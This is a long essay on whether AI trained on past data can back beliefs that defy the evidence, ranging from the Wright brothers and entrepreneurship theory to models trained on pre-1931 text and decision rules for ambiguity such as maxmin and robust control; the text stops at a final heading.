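Entrepreneurs sometimes succeed with a plan that no record of past cases would have recommended. *Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024), a paper on business strategy, uses the invention of the aeroplane to argue that a program trained on past data could not do this. Felin and Holweg think people can hold a belief against the evidence and then act to produce new evidence, whereas a program can only reflect the data it has. Their argument depends on what people knew about flight before 1903. It also touches on an older dispute among scholars of entrepreneurship about whether opportunities exist before anyone acts on them.

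### The case against flying machines

In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte used birds to argue that people would never fly. He said that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds could fly, that the largest flying birds struggled to take off, and that ostriches and emus stayed on the ground. The astronomer Simon Newcomb added in 1901 that flying animals range in size from insects up to the condor. He thought no combination of known materials would lift a person. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, declined to join an aeronautical society because he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation.

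Experience seemed to support them. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896. In 1903 a crowd watched the scientist Samuel Langley's machine fail, and the New York Times estimated that success would take one million to ten million years of work. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

Felin and Holweg argue that anyone who had weighed the evidence on flight in the approved way, giving extra weight to eminent scientists, would have concluded that it was impossible. Wilbur Wright wrote in a letter that he had been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". Felin and Holweg use the term "data-belief asymmetry" for cases like this, where a belief is stronger than the existing evidence supports. Like Ramsey, they measure the strength of a belief by a person's willingness to act on it.

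The brothers divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering so they could work on each separately. When they studied birds, they watched how the wings moved in a turn and paid little attention to weight. They asked the Smithsonian Institution for records of earlier attempts. They chose Kitty Hawk in North Carolina after asking the Weather Bureau where they could find steady wind, open space, soft sand and privacy.

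Their work on lift shows what an experiment could add. Engineers of the time calculated lift as

L = k × A × V² × C

where A is the wing's area, V the speed of the air, C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant for air pressure. The usual value of k was 0.005, with lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles an hour. For a wing of 290 square feet in a 20-mile-an-hour wind, with C at 0.5, the formula gives 290 pounds. The brothers' 1901 glider lifted far less than such calculations promised. They built a wind tunnel and measured how lift changed with the shape and angle of small model wings, and from their glides they worked out that k was nearer 0.0033. The same wing then lifts only about 191 pounds.

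Felin and Holweg attribute the discrepancy to Lilienthal's figures for lift, while historians have since attributed more of it to k. Either way, a rule fitted to the published numbers would have been badly wrong, and fitting it to more of the same numbers would not have corrected it.

Felin and Holweg conclude that a theory has to come before the data, because it determines which data are worth collecting. They contrast this with a popular account of AI by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in which data lead to predictions and predictions to decisions. They accept that account for routine decisions, but think that for rare and important ones the useful data do not exist until somebody acts. They add that if all firms use the same prediction program, they will reach similar conclusions, so a firm can create new value only from a belief its rivals do not share. This is close to Knight's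 view that profit comes from the errors of competitors.

### How far the brothers defied the data

LeConte's birds were only part of the evidence. Lilienthal's glides, about 2,000 in all, had shown that a wing could carry a person. Langley's piloted machine failed in 1903, but his unmanned, steam-powered model had flown more than half a mile in 1896. Heavier-than-air machines could therefore already fly under power, and the open question was whether one could carry a pilot who could steer it.

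An engineer could also have estimated how powerful an engine the pilot would need. Suppose the machine and pilot together weigh 700 pounds and, without power, glide eight feet forward for each foot they drop. The drag is then about 700 / 8, or 87.5 pounds. At 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet a second, overcoming that drag takes 87.5 × 44, or 3,850 foot-pounds a second. One horsepower is 550 foot-pounds a second, so the machine needs 7 horsepower, or about 10.5 if the propellers waste a third. Car makers were building lighter petrol engines every year, and the engine that the brothers' mechanic made for them produced about 12 horsepower. Extrapolating from gliders and engines would therefore have given much more reason for hope than extrapolating from ostriches.

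Felin and Holweg themselves write that the Wright brothers' confidence grew as they studied how flight works, which is ordinary learning from evidence. The brothers differed from Newcomb in which evidence they looked at, and it is less clear that they ignored any.

Felin and Holweg admit that they chose their example opportunistically and that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a belief is deluded or merely early. Like the Wrights, inventors of perpetual-motion machines defied the evidence, and so did many would-be aviators whose designs never left the ground. To know whether defying the evidence is a good policy, we would need to count all these failures as well as successes like the Wrights'.

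Nor does acting on an unlikely idea require a strong belief in it. Suppose someone in 1900 gives her design a 2% chance of working. A working machine would be worth $100,000 and costs $5,000 to build, so building it at once has an expected value of −$3,000. But for $200 she can first use a wind tunnel that passes every workable design and one unworkable design in ten. Her design will pass with a probability of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11.8%, and she will build only if it does. The plan's expected value is

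0.02 × $100,000 − 0.118 × $5,000 − $200 = $1,210

She should pay for the test even though she thinks the project will almost certainly fail. A program that maximised expected value would do the same.

Felin and Holweg can fairly answer that somebody must first think of the wind tunnel and know what to measure in it, whereas the calculation takes the test as given. So their case is stronger as an argument about who proposes the experiment than as one about beliefs, and it leaves open whether a program could propose it.

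*A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, posted in April 2024 while the paper it reviews was awaiting publication, argues that instructions can make a language model hold beliefs that go beyond the data. Its author asked a model whether a table is conscious, and it answered no. When he told it to act as a creative scientist who justifies unexpected phenomena, it wrote a short argument that the table is conscious. He also points out that an experiment is a sequence of actions, as a text is a sequence of words, so a model that learns to predict suitable words might learn to predict suitable actions.

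The first of these replies proves little, because a model that defends conscious tables on instruction would also defend perpetual motion. The second is better, because Felin and Holweg's argument does not rule out a program that runs experiments and learns from the results. The reviewer agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model cannot produce new knowledge about its surroundings if it cannot act on them. The limit then applies to programs that only read, such as the lender's formula. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), which introduces an issue of the journal that published Felin and Holweg, lists causal reasoning among AI's significant limitations, but cites research in which models wrote and assessed business strategies about as well as experienced professionals. Those comparisons concern how plausible a strategy looks, which is easier to judge than whether it would work.

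### Finding an opportunity or making one

Felin and Holweg describe people who bring about what they believe in. Other scholars doubt that opportunities have to be created. In Israel Kirzner's account, an entrepreneur notices an opportunity that others have overlooked. If oranges cost $1 in one town and $2 in the next, anyone who notices can buy in the first and sell in the second. The price gap existed before the entrepreneur noticed it, and her trading tends to close it.

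Scott Shane and Sankaran Venkataraman extended this view to new products in *The Promise of Entrepreneurship as a Field of Research* (2000). They held that opportunities exist objectively, but that people recognise different ones because they know different things. Shane studied eight groups of entrepreneurs who saw a chance to use the same invention, a three-dimensional printing process from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each group proposed a different use, related to what its members already knew.

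Sharon Alvarez and Jay Barney set out the opposing theory in *Discovery and Creation* (2007). On the creation view, an opportunity does not exist until an entrepreneur acts. She tries something, sees how customers respond, changes her plan and tries again, and the resulting market is partly her own work. Alvarez and Barney argue that someone who discovers an existing opportunity faces risk in Knight's sense, because she can in principle collect information about its outcomes and probabilities, while someone who creates one faces uncertainty, because that information does not exist yet.

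Evidence that separates the discovery and creation theories is hard to find. Shane's eight groups may have discovered eight existing opportunities, or each may have created its own. Observers usually recognise an opportunity only after someone has acted on it, and by then both theories can explain what happened.

The aeroplane fits both the discovery and the creation view of opportunities. Air could support a wing of the right shape long before 1903, and the Wright brothers discovered how. A passenger business also needed airfields, trained pilots, new laws and demand for tickets, all of which people had to create.

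Stratos Ramoglou and Eric Tsang proposed a position between discovery and creation in *A Realist Perspective of Entrepreneurship* (2016). They treat an opportunity as a propensity, something that could become real under the right conditions, as a seed could become a plant. An entrepreneur's beliefs cannot change whether enough people could come to want a product. But the profit does not exist until somebody acts, and nobody can be certain beforehand that the propensity is there.

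The two theories have different consequences for a program that predicts success from a table of past ventures. If opportunities are discovered, such a program could be excellent at finding them, because it can compare far more prices, patents and customer complaints than a person can. Its owner would still have to act before rivals with similar programs did, as investors must with a published trading signal.

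If entrepreneurs create opportunities, what a founder does later matters as much as what she starts with. Write x for the venture's description at the start and a for the course its founder later takes. The record gives

P(success | x) = Σ P(a | x) × P(success | x, a)

added up over all the courses that past founders took. Suppose 80% of the founders of meal-delivery firms bought vans and 10% of those succeeded, while 20% hired cyclists and 40% of those succeeded. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 16%. A new founder who intends to use drones will also get 16%, although nobody in the table tried drones. The figure describes other people's choices, and it may be far too high or too low for hers.

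An investor who backs 200 such founders can still use the 16% if most of them behave much as earlier founders did. Creation theory therefore gives less support than it first seems to for the claim that statistics are useless for new ventures. It supports the narrower claim that the average becomes a poor guide to a founder as her plan departs from the plans of the founders it was calculated from.

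On Ramoglou and Tsang's view, a program might be better at rejecting ventures than at choosing them. A venture can succeed only if all its necessary conditions hold, and a record of failures can show that one is missing. But rejection is safe only if the missing condition is in fact necessary. LeConte rejected powered flight because he mistook a weight limit on birds for one on flying machines.

### Predicting the wheel

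Kay and King remark that anyone able to put a probability on the invention of the wheel would already have invented it. This is a short version of an older argument, which the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre told as a story about the Stone Age in *After Virtue* (1981) and credited to Karl Popper. To give an event a probability, a person must be able to say what the event is. Anyone who can describe a wheel as a round object that turns on an axle has already invented it, so nobody can predict the invention before it happens.

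The last step works for the wheel, where the idea was the hard part, but not for flight. People had described flying machines for centuries without being able to build one, and the New York Times made a forecast about them, although a poor one. Many business decisions are more like flight. The manufacturer can describe his factory extension in detail and still not know whether it will be profitable.

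A person can also estimate the chance that something new will turn up without specifying what it will be. Suppose a clerk has sorted 1,000 patent applications by type, and 50 of the types appeared exactly once. If she picks an application at random, there is a 5% chance that no other in the pile is of the same type. She can therefore expect about a 5% chance that the next application to arrive will be of a type she has never seen. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, and it assumes that applications keep coming from the same source. An insurer might use it to set a reserve against surprises, but it wouldn't help an inventor, because it doesn't identify the new type.

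*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) applies the same estimate to language models, because a discovery is by definition absent from the training text. It places discoveries on a small frontier of conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond. Even this frontier does not fully separate discoveries from hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. A model that guesses beyond its data will therefore produce both, and someone has to tell them apart.

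The wheel argument also applies equally to people and programs. A Stone Age human could not have predicted the wheel either. The argument is about predicting an idea before it exists and does not explain how anyone comes to have the idea, so it gives no reason to think a program could not invent the wheel if a human could.

### Models that have read only old text

Felin and Holweg suggest that a language model trained on the text available in 1633 would have sided against Galileo. Researchers have begun to build models that could be used to test claims of this kind. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. For comparison, they trained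 a second model of the same design on modern web text, using the same amount of computing.

They gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable it found the wording. If a model gives probability p to a text of B bytes, the measure is

−log₂(p) / B

which is the number of bits per byte. For a sentence of 100 bytes, a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 makes the whole sentence about a million times less probable. The average rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

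Unfamiliar names and phrases, or odd ways of describing recent events, could also cause a rise like this. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of Classical Chinese, therefore cites an earlier recommendation to compare any rise with a control model. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *A Language Model from 1913*, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Three models with historical cut-offs gave lower probabilities to later events, while a modern model's figures stayed roughly flat. This is good evidence that the cut-offs mostly work, but it shows little about whether a model could have foreseen any of the events.

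Later knowledge still gets into models trained on old texts, and a single leaked sentence could ruin a test of whether a model can rediscover something. Levine and colleagues found knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws in an early version of talkie, and some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany in the full version. Leaks can occur when an old book has a modern introduction or a library has recorded the wrong date. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library had dated by the year their first volume appeared. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a physics model's description, mentions that the standard GPT-1900 model includes some data from after 1900.

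Luo and colleagues also asked the models about particular events. The conversational version of talkie correctly explained and dated 34.5% of those before its cut-off, compared with 6.2% for the better version of their own 7-billion-parameter model and 5.6% for GPT-1900. For events after the cut-offs, no model exceeded 0.1%. This is only limited evidence that the models had not read about later events, because a model that recalls only about 6% of the events before its cut-off may also have read later facts that it fails to repeat.

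These models are weak by current standards, partly because computers transcribed their training text from scanned pages and made many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text that people had typed. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Their corpus is also about a fiftieth of the 13 trillion tokens that Felin and Holweg give for the largest models of early 2024. Felin and Holweg would reply that a child learns to speak even though she hears only about 36.5 million words in her first five years. They acknowledge that she also learns from sight, touch and her other senses.

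The most direct evidence on novelty comes from a programming test. Levine and colleagues showed their old-text models a few example programs in Python, a language invented decades after 1930, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, well below the share modern models solved, though it rose slowly with model size. Every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. One example program shifted each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the program that shifts it back by changing a plus sign to a minus, which is a small but real step beyond the training text.

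Predictions from the language model talkie deserve little weight. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model predicted a second world war was unlikely, although its answer included dangerous tensions between China and Japan. Its prediction for 2026 was that steamships would take ten days from London to New York. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five, so the answer seems to reflect the large amount of nineteenth-century text in its training data rather than a projected trend.

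Levine and colleagues propose the harder test of whether such a model can arrive at later inventions like the helicopter or Alan Turing's theory of computing. They also mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. They have not reported results for either. *GPT-1905*, by the developer mhla, describes a model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on text that stops just before Einstein's 1905 papers. It gives no results on whether the model can reach his ideas, and failure by such small models would prove little.

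A fair test of Felin and Holweg's claim would need more than one famous success. Researchers could take a model trained on nothing written after 1902, list a hundred proposals debated at the time, including many that later failed, and ask the model for the probability that each would succeed. They could score the answers as a forecasting tournament does and compare them with the published opinions of scientists of the day. The comparison matters because Kelvin also doubted powered flight, so a model that made the same error would have done no worse than he did on that question.

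Models with recent cut-offs are stronger. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of dated web text, with a separate version for each month from 2013 to 2024. On several standard tests, these models came close to ordinary models of similar size. Portfolios chosen using their representations of text earned good returns for their risk, nearly matching those from models that had seen later text. So a program can extract useful information about the future from text written beforehand, at least where there are many companies to average over and new results every month.

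Open-ended research is harder for AI systems. *InquiTree* (2026) tested them on steps from 30 research papers, and all but one model did worse on papers published after its training data ended. This is consistent with Felin and Holweg's view, but some of the cut-off dates are estimates, and 30 papers is a small sample. The decline also shows only that familiar papers are easier, not that the models failed on the new ones.

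### When a new idea is cheap to check

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes a counterexample to Felin and Holweg's claim, published a year later, that a language model cannot solve new problems. The researchers worked on the cap set problem, using a grid in eight dimensions with three positions along each, which makes 3⁸, or 6,561, points. The task is to choose as many points as possible so that no three lie on a line. A language model wrote short programs for choosing points, a separate program threw out invalid answers and scored the rest, and the best programs went back to the language model as examples to improve. The search found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known set had 496.

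The set was not in anyone's training data, and anyone can verify it in moments. In this grid, two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and check that the third point is never in the set. The language model could make any number of bad guesses because this check removed them with almost no computation.

A written proof takes longer to check than a set of points, but mathematicians can translate it into a formal language such as Lean so that a computer can verify each step. They still have to check that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant. If it does, a verified proof is valid regardless of how it was found.

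Mathematicians had chosen the cap set problem and defined what counted as a better answer, so the search did not involve deciding what was worth looking for, the part of the Wrights' work that Felin and Holweg care about most. But the search did produce new data by trying things out, so their description of AI as confined to past data does not fit it.

The cost of checking a guess limits how many guesses a searcher can afford to try. If a guess is right with probability p and a check costs c, a searcher spends about c / p per success. If one guess in a million is right and each check costs a hundredth of a cent, a success costs about $100. If the only way to check an idea is to build a factory, and each failure loses $300,000, a success costs about $30 million in failures even when one idea in a hundred is good.

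A market test is also slower and less clear than checking a proof. A good product can fail in a recession, and a poor one can succeed because a rival's factory burned down. Entering the market may change it, so an entrepreneur cannot always try a second idea under the same conditions. Customers who want a product this year may not want it next year, after the entrepreneur has built a factory to make it.

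Entrepreneurs therefore look for cheaper tests that answer part of the question. The Wrights tested small model wings in a wind tunnel before they built their 1902 glider, and a manufacturer can sell a small batch before expanding his factory. Such tests help a program as much as a person. They tell us least about questions that depend on many people, such as whether an industry will adopt a new machine.

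Sometimes a buyer defines success in terms that anybody can check. In 1907 the United States Army asked for a flying machine that could carry two people at 40 miles an hour and stay up for an hour, and in 1909 it paid the Wrights $30,000 for one that did. The brothers knew what they had to achieve and could practise it beforehand. Nobody could have written a similar specification for a profitable airline in 1909, because its success would depend on what passengers, rivals and governments did over the following decades.

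## Ellsberg's urn, maxmin choice and robust control

Someone considering starting an airline in 1909 could not have calculated her chance of success, but she might have put it between 5% and 40%. Decision theorists have developed rules for choosing with a range like this instead of a single probability, and programmers have built some of them into learning agents. The rules are meant for ambiguity, where only the probabilities are unknown.

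### Thirty red balls and sixty others

In Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. In the version on EconPort, a website for economics experiments, a player bets on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. She first chooses between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. People typically choose red. She then chooses between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow and one that pays $100 if it is black or yellow. People typically choose black or yellow, which they know covers 60 of the 90 balls.

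Write R, B and Y for her probabilities of the three colours. If she always takes the likelier bet, her choices imply

R > B

B + Y > R + Y

Subtracting Y from both sides of the lower line gives B > R, which contradicts the upper line, so no single set of probabilities fits both choices.

Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, published the problem in 1961 as a challenge to Savage's theory of personal probability. One of Savage's axioms requires people to ignore any prize that two bets have in common. The second pair of bets adds a $100 prize for yellow to each bet in the first pair, so anyone who prefers red in the first must prefer red or yellow in the second. Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people violate the axiom and don't wish to obey it, yet their behaviour is "deliberate and orderly". If he was right, Friedman's advice to treat people as if they assigned a probability to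 every event can fail even for a draw from an urn.

It is less certain how many people choose this way. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the point at which people become indifferent between bets with known and unknown odds. They found ambiguity aversion to be only a secondary phenomenon. For someone designing a program, whether the cautious choices are sensible matters more than how common they are.

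### Judging each option by its worst case

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule in 1989 that fits Ellsberg's choices. The decision-maker keeps a whole set C of probability distributions and values each action a at

V(a) = min Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

where s runs over the possible outcomes, u(a, s) is how much she values the result, and the minimum is over all the distributions p in C. She then takes the action with the highest V, which is why economists call this the maxmin rule.

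The urn may hold anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. A bet on red is worth $33.33 whatever the mix, while a bet on black could be worth nothing. A bet on red or yellow is worth only $33.33 if there are no yellow balls, while a bet on black or yellow is always worth $66.67. The rule therefore picks red over black, and black or yellow over red or yellow. It avoids the contradiction because the worst urn for the bet on black has no black balls, while the worst urn for the bet on red or yellow has no yellow ones.

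The decision theorist Howard Raiffa raised an objection in 1961. Suppose the player tosses a fair coin and takes the bet on red if it lands heads and the bet on black or yellow if it lands tails. Whatever ball is drawn, exactly one of those bets pays, so she has a 50% chance of $100. If she does the same with the two bets she rejected, her chance is also 50%. She prefers each part of the first package to the matching part of the second, yet both packages give her the same chance of winning. A defender of maxmin can reply that the coin protects her against the worst urn for each bet at once, so a mixture of two poor bets can be better than either. The reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the principle that someone who prefers each part of a package should prefer the whole, which many people find as natural as Ellsberg's choices.

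The maxmin rule can also lead a player to reverse her choice when she learns something new. Suppose she holds the bet on black or yellow and learns that the ball is not yellow. If she updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, her probability of red now lies between one third and 1, and her probability of black between 0 and two thirds. Under maxmin she now prefers red, so she would pay to swap her bet for the one she turned down earlier.

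Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, changes the update to prevent this. It gives each distribution an extra number, equal to the value of the outcomes the news has ruled out. If the urn holds k yellow balls, that value is k/90 × $100 for either bet. When she adds it back, the bet on black or yellow is still worth $66.67 in every possible urn, while the bet on red or yellow could be worth as little as $33.33, so she keeps to her plan.

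### A slot machine whose odds may change

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, wrote a small program that uses this update. When they gave it a single distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. They also tested it on a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers that each pay 1 or nothing. Lever one pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever two with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism sets new probabilities within those ranges before every pull.

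The worst case is 0.3 on lever one and 0.4 on lever two, so the program always pulls lever two, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 a pull. It would not switch even if lever one repeatedly paid well. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an opponent could make lever one look attractive, then lower its odds as soon as the program switched.

Aryal and colleagues' comparison favors the maxmin program because each Bayesian agent it beat began certain of one extreme combination of odds. An agent certain of 0.7 for lever one and 0.4 for lever two pulls lever one, and if the odds are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 a pull compared with the better lever. The maxmin program pulls lever two and can lose at most 0.3 a pull by the same measure. But Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian agent that gave every permitted combination equal weight would also pull lever two. They have shown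 that the Bayesian agent needs an assumption that the ranges do not supply, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests.

A program can also learn without giving up much of the maxmin program's guarantee. In 2002 Peter Auer and colleagues published an algorithm for slot machines whose payouts an opponent controls. It picks levers at random, favouring those that have paid well but continuing to try the others. Over 10,000 pulls of a two-lever machine, its expected earnings fall short of the better lever's by at most about 0.03 a pull. Here that would guarantee expected earnings of about 0.37 a pull, slightly less than the maxmin program's 0.4. If the odds stayed at 0.7 and 0.4, the algorithm would earn at least about 0.67 a pull on average, while the maxmin program would still earn 0.4.

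### Learning which lever to avoid

The program does learn in another experiment. One lever gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the program is not told which is which. The world may also be risky, in which case the lever that gives rewards more often sometimes loses 1,000. The reported losses imply that this happens on about one pull in a hundred, and that a run lasts 100 pulls. The program assigns ordinary probabilities to which lever gives rewards more often, but it assigns none to whether the world is risky and instead plans for the worst case.

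| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Maxmin | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Maxmin | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The losses are relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true world. A loss of 9.6 is the expected loss from pulling the trapped lever once, so in a typical risky world the maxmin program tried that lever, identified it as the better-paying one and then stopped pulling it. It did much the same in a typical safe world, where it pulled the worse lever 99 times out of 100. Because it avoids the better lever, it never collects the evidence that the lever is safe.

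A Bayesian agent with the right expectations did as well as the maxmin program when risk was common and far better when it was rare. If only one world in a hundred is risky, the Bayesian agent would lose less than 10 a run on average, including the occasional disaster, while the maxmin program would lose almost 40. Maxmin is therefore worth using only when the designers have good reason to distrust their estimate of the danger.

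Aryal and colleagues also tested the program on Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take one box or both after someone has predicted the choice. The first box holds $1. The second holds $10 if the predictor expects the player to take it alone, and is otherwise empty. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the second box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so taking only the second is better when α is above 0.55. The program chose the option with the higher average payoff. Causal decision theorists would always take both boxes, because the choice cannot change a prediction already made. The experiment involved no Knightian uncertainty, since the program knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. A house buyer has a harder problem if he does not know how owners will respond to his offers.

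### An opponent who pays for each distortion

The maxmin rule treats every distribution in the set alike. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a gentler approach, robust control, for a decision-maker who has one model and only partly trusts it. She imagines an opponent who changes the model's probabilities to hurt her, but who pays a penalty that grows as he moves away from it. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, explain how to measure the distance. If p is her model and q the opponent's version, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

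D(q, p) = Σ q(x) × ln(q(x) / p(x))

which is zero when the two agree. With x for the payoff and a positive number θ for the price of distortion, the value of a gamble is

min [ Σ q(x) × x + θ × D(q, p) ] = −θ × ln E[exp(−x/θ)]

where the minimum is over the opponent's choices of q. The expected value E on the right uses her own model, so she never has to search for the opponent's best move.

Suppose she can have $45 for certain or an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble's expected value is $50. At θ = 500, distortion is heavily penalized, so the opponent lowers the chance of winning only to about 45%. The gamble is worth −500 × ln(0.909), or about $47.50, and she takes it. At θ = 50, the opponent lowers the chance to about 12%. The gamble is worth −50 × ln(0.568), or about $28.30, and she takes the $45. Her choice changes at a θ of about 250. The gamble's value approaches $50 as θ grows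 without limit, and approaches the worst payoff, $0, as θ shrinks towards zero.

Sargent and Stachurski point out that the same formula describes someone who trusts her model completely but dislikes risk. An observer could not tell from these choices whether she distrusts her model or dislikes risk. Programmers can therefore use existing methods for risk-averse agents to protect against some modelling errors.

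Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing θ by asking how easily past data could distinguish her model from the opponent's version. If she has seen 100 results of the gamble, a statistician using them to decide between a 50% and a 45% chance of winning will be wrong about 31% of the time, so a careful person might guard against 45%. The same results would almost never leave him in doubt between 50% and 12%, which makes θ = 50 look excessive. This is a sensible way to allow for a shortage of data, but it gives little help if the odds may be about to change, since the old results could rule out 12% for the past but not for next year.

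### From one gamble to a sequence of decisions

Most programs make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. Engineers describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, which is a list of states, the actions available in each, the reward for each action and the probability of moving to every other state. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods for cases where those probabilities are known only to lie within some set. The value v(x) of being in state x satisfies

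v(x) = max [ r(x, a) + β × min Σ P(x′) × v(x′) ]

The decision-maker chooses the action a, an opponent chooses the probabilities P from the set for that state and action, r is the immediate reward, and β is the weight on the next period.

Suppose a machine earns $10,000 a month at full speed and $7,000 at low speed, and is worthless once it breaks. The chance that it breaks in a given month is between 5% and 20% at full speed and between 1% and 4% at low speed. With β at 0.9, and amounts in thousands of dollars, the worst-case values of the two speeds are

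full speed: 10 + 0.9 × 0.80 × v

low speed: 7 + 0.9 × 0.96 × v

A computer can start by setting v, the value of still having the machine next month, to zero. Full speed is then better and gives a value of 10. Using 10 as the new v gives 17.2, and using 17.2 gives about 22.4, both still at full speed. In the next round a working machine is valuable enough to protect, so low speed is better, with a value of 26.3 against 26.1 for full speed. Further rounds settle at low speed and a value of about 51.5. Running at full speed throughout would be worth only 35.7 in the worst case. With the lowest breakage rates, full speed would have been better, with a value of about 69 against 64 for low speed.

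Sargent and Stachurski prove that when there are finitely many states, repeated calculation of this kind converges to a single answer for any set of probabilities the user supplies. They also allow a penalty in place of a fixed set. When the penalty uses the divergence above, the inner minimum becomes the logarithmic formula. A robust program therefore adds only one step to a standard algorithm.

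The extra step can make the program more pessimistic than intended, because the opponent picks the worst probabilities separately for each state and action, even if no single cause could make them all bad together. The list of states is also fixed, so if a new law forbids anyone to run a working machine, the program has no state for that situation and can't assign it a value.

### When the truth lies outside the set

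An ordinary Bayesian agent can become confidently wrong when none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 40% or 70% of the time and considers the two equally likely, but the coin is fair. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the agent will favour 40% by about 800 to 1, because 40% fits the tosses better than 70% does, and more tosses will make it more confident. It will then pay 58 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands tails, expecting to gain 2 cents, but will lose 8 cents on average.

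Aryal and colleagues argue that every real agent is in this position, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated. A maxmin agent that treats any chance of heads from 40% to 70% as possible values the ticket on tails at only 30 cents, so it avoids the bad bet. This works because a range is easier to get right than a single number. But the agent's guarantee holds only if the true chance is in the range. If the coin lands heads 20% of the time, the agent will value a ticket on heads at 40 cents when it is worth 20.

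Somebody therefore has to choose the range well, and one proposal is to estimate it from data. Li, Fei and Fei (2025), in *Randomized Optimal Control Problem via Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty*, study an agent that knows only upper and lower limits on how much its surroundings fluctuate. To estimate these limits, they divide past data into batches, calculate the variance of each batch and take the smallest and the largest. The user must still choose the batch size, and the variances of small batches will differ by chance even if the underlying fluctuation hasn't changed. If the surroundings later fluctuate more than they did in any past batch, they will fall outside the limits.

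Missing outcomes are a more serious problem than missing probabilities. The imagined opponent in robust control may raise the probability of an outcome that is unlikely under the model, but he can't raise a probability that the model sets to zero, because the divergence would be infinite. The gambler who had never heard of 00 could therefore use robust control at the roulette table and still be unprepared for it. The maxmin rule would also leave him unprepared if none of the distributions in his set included 00. He could add an outcome called "anything else", but he would have to decide how much it would cost him, and a large enough cost would stop him from ever betting.

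### Caution learned from earlier surprises

A program might instead learn how to handle unfamiliar inputs. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, trained 20 neural networks to choose between urns of red, white and green marbles. The networks learned from the same kinds of urn but started from different random settings, so their outputs tended to match for familiar colours and differ for new ones. Such differences are commonly used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

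A further network then made the choices, using the average and spread of the 20 valuations for each urn. It trained on urns that also contained blue marbles, which were new to the 20 earlier networks. In one version blue marbles always lost the player a point, and in another they always gained one. Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested both versions on yellow marbles, which were new to all the networks. The version that had lost points on blue tended to avoid urns with yellow marbles, and the version that had gained points tended to choose them.

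So a program can learn an attitude to ambiguity from examples, without a built-in maxmin rule, by treating new things as a class. A trader reasons similarly when he expects an unpublished signal to decay because earlier ones did. The attitude is useful only to the extent that new surprises resemble old ones, and here the designers decided what blue marbles would be worth. A yellow marble was also a mild surprise, since it still came out of an urn and earned or lost points.

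Grau-Moya and colleagues note that ambiguity turns into ordinary risk as an agent gathers data, because the distributions it considers possible converge. They therefore treat caution as a measure for the early stages of learning. This approach suits a program that will draw thousands of marbles, but it is less useful to the paper firm, which has only one mill and can sell it only once.

### When the worst case should decide

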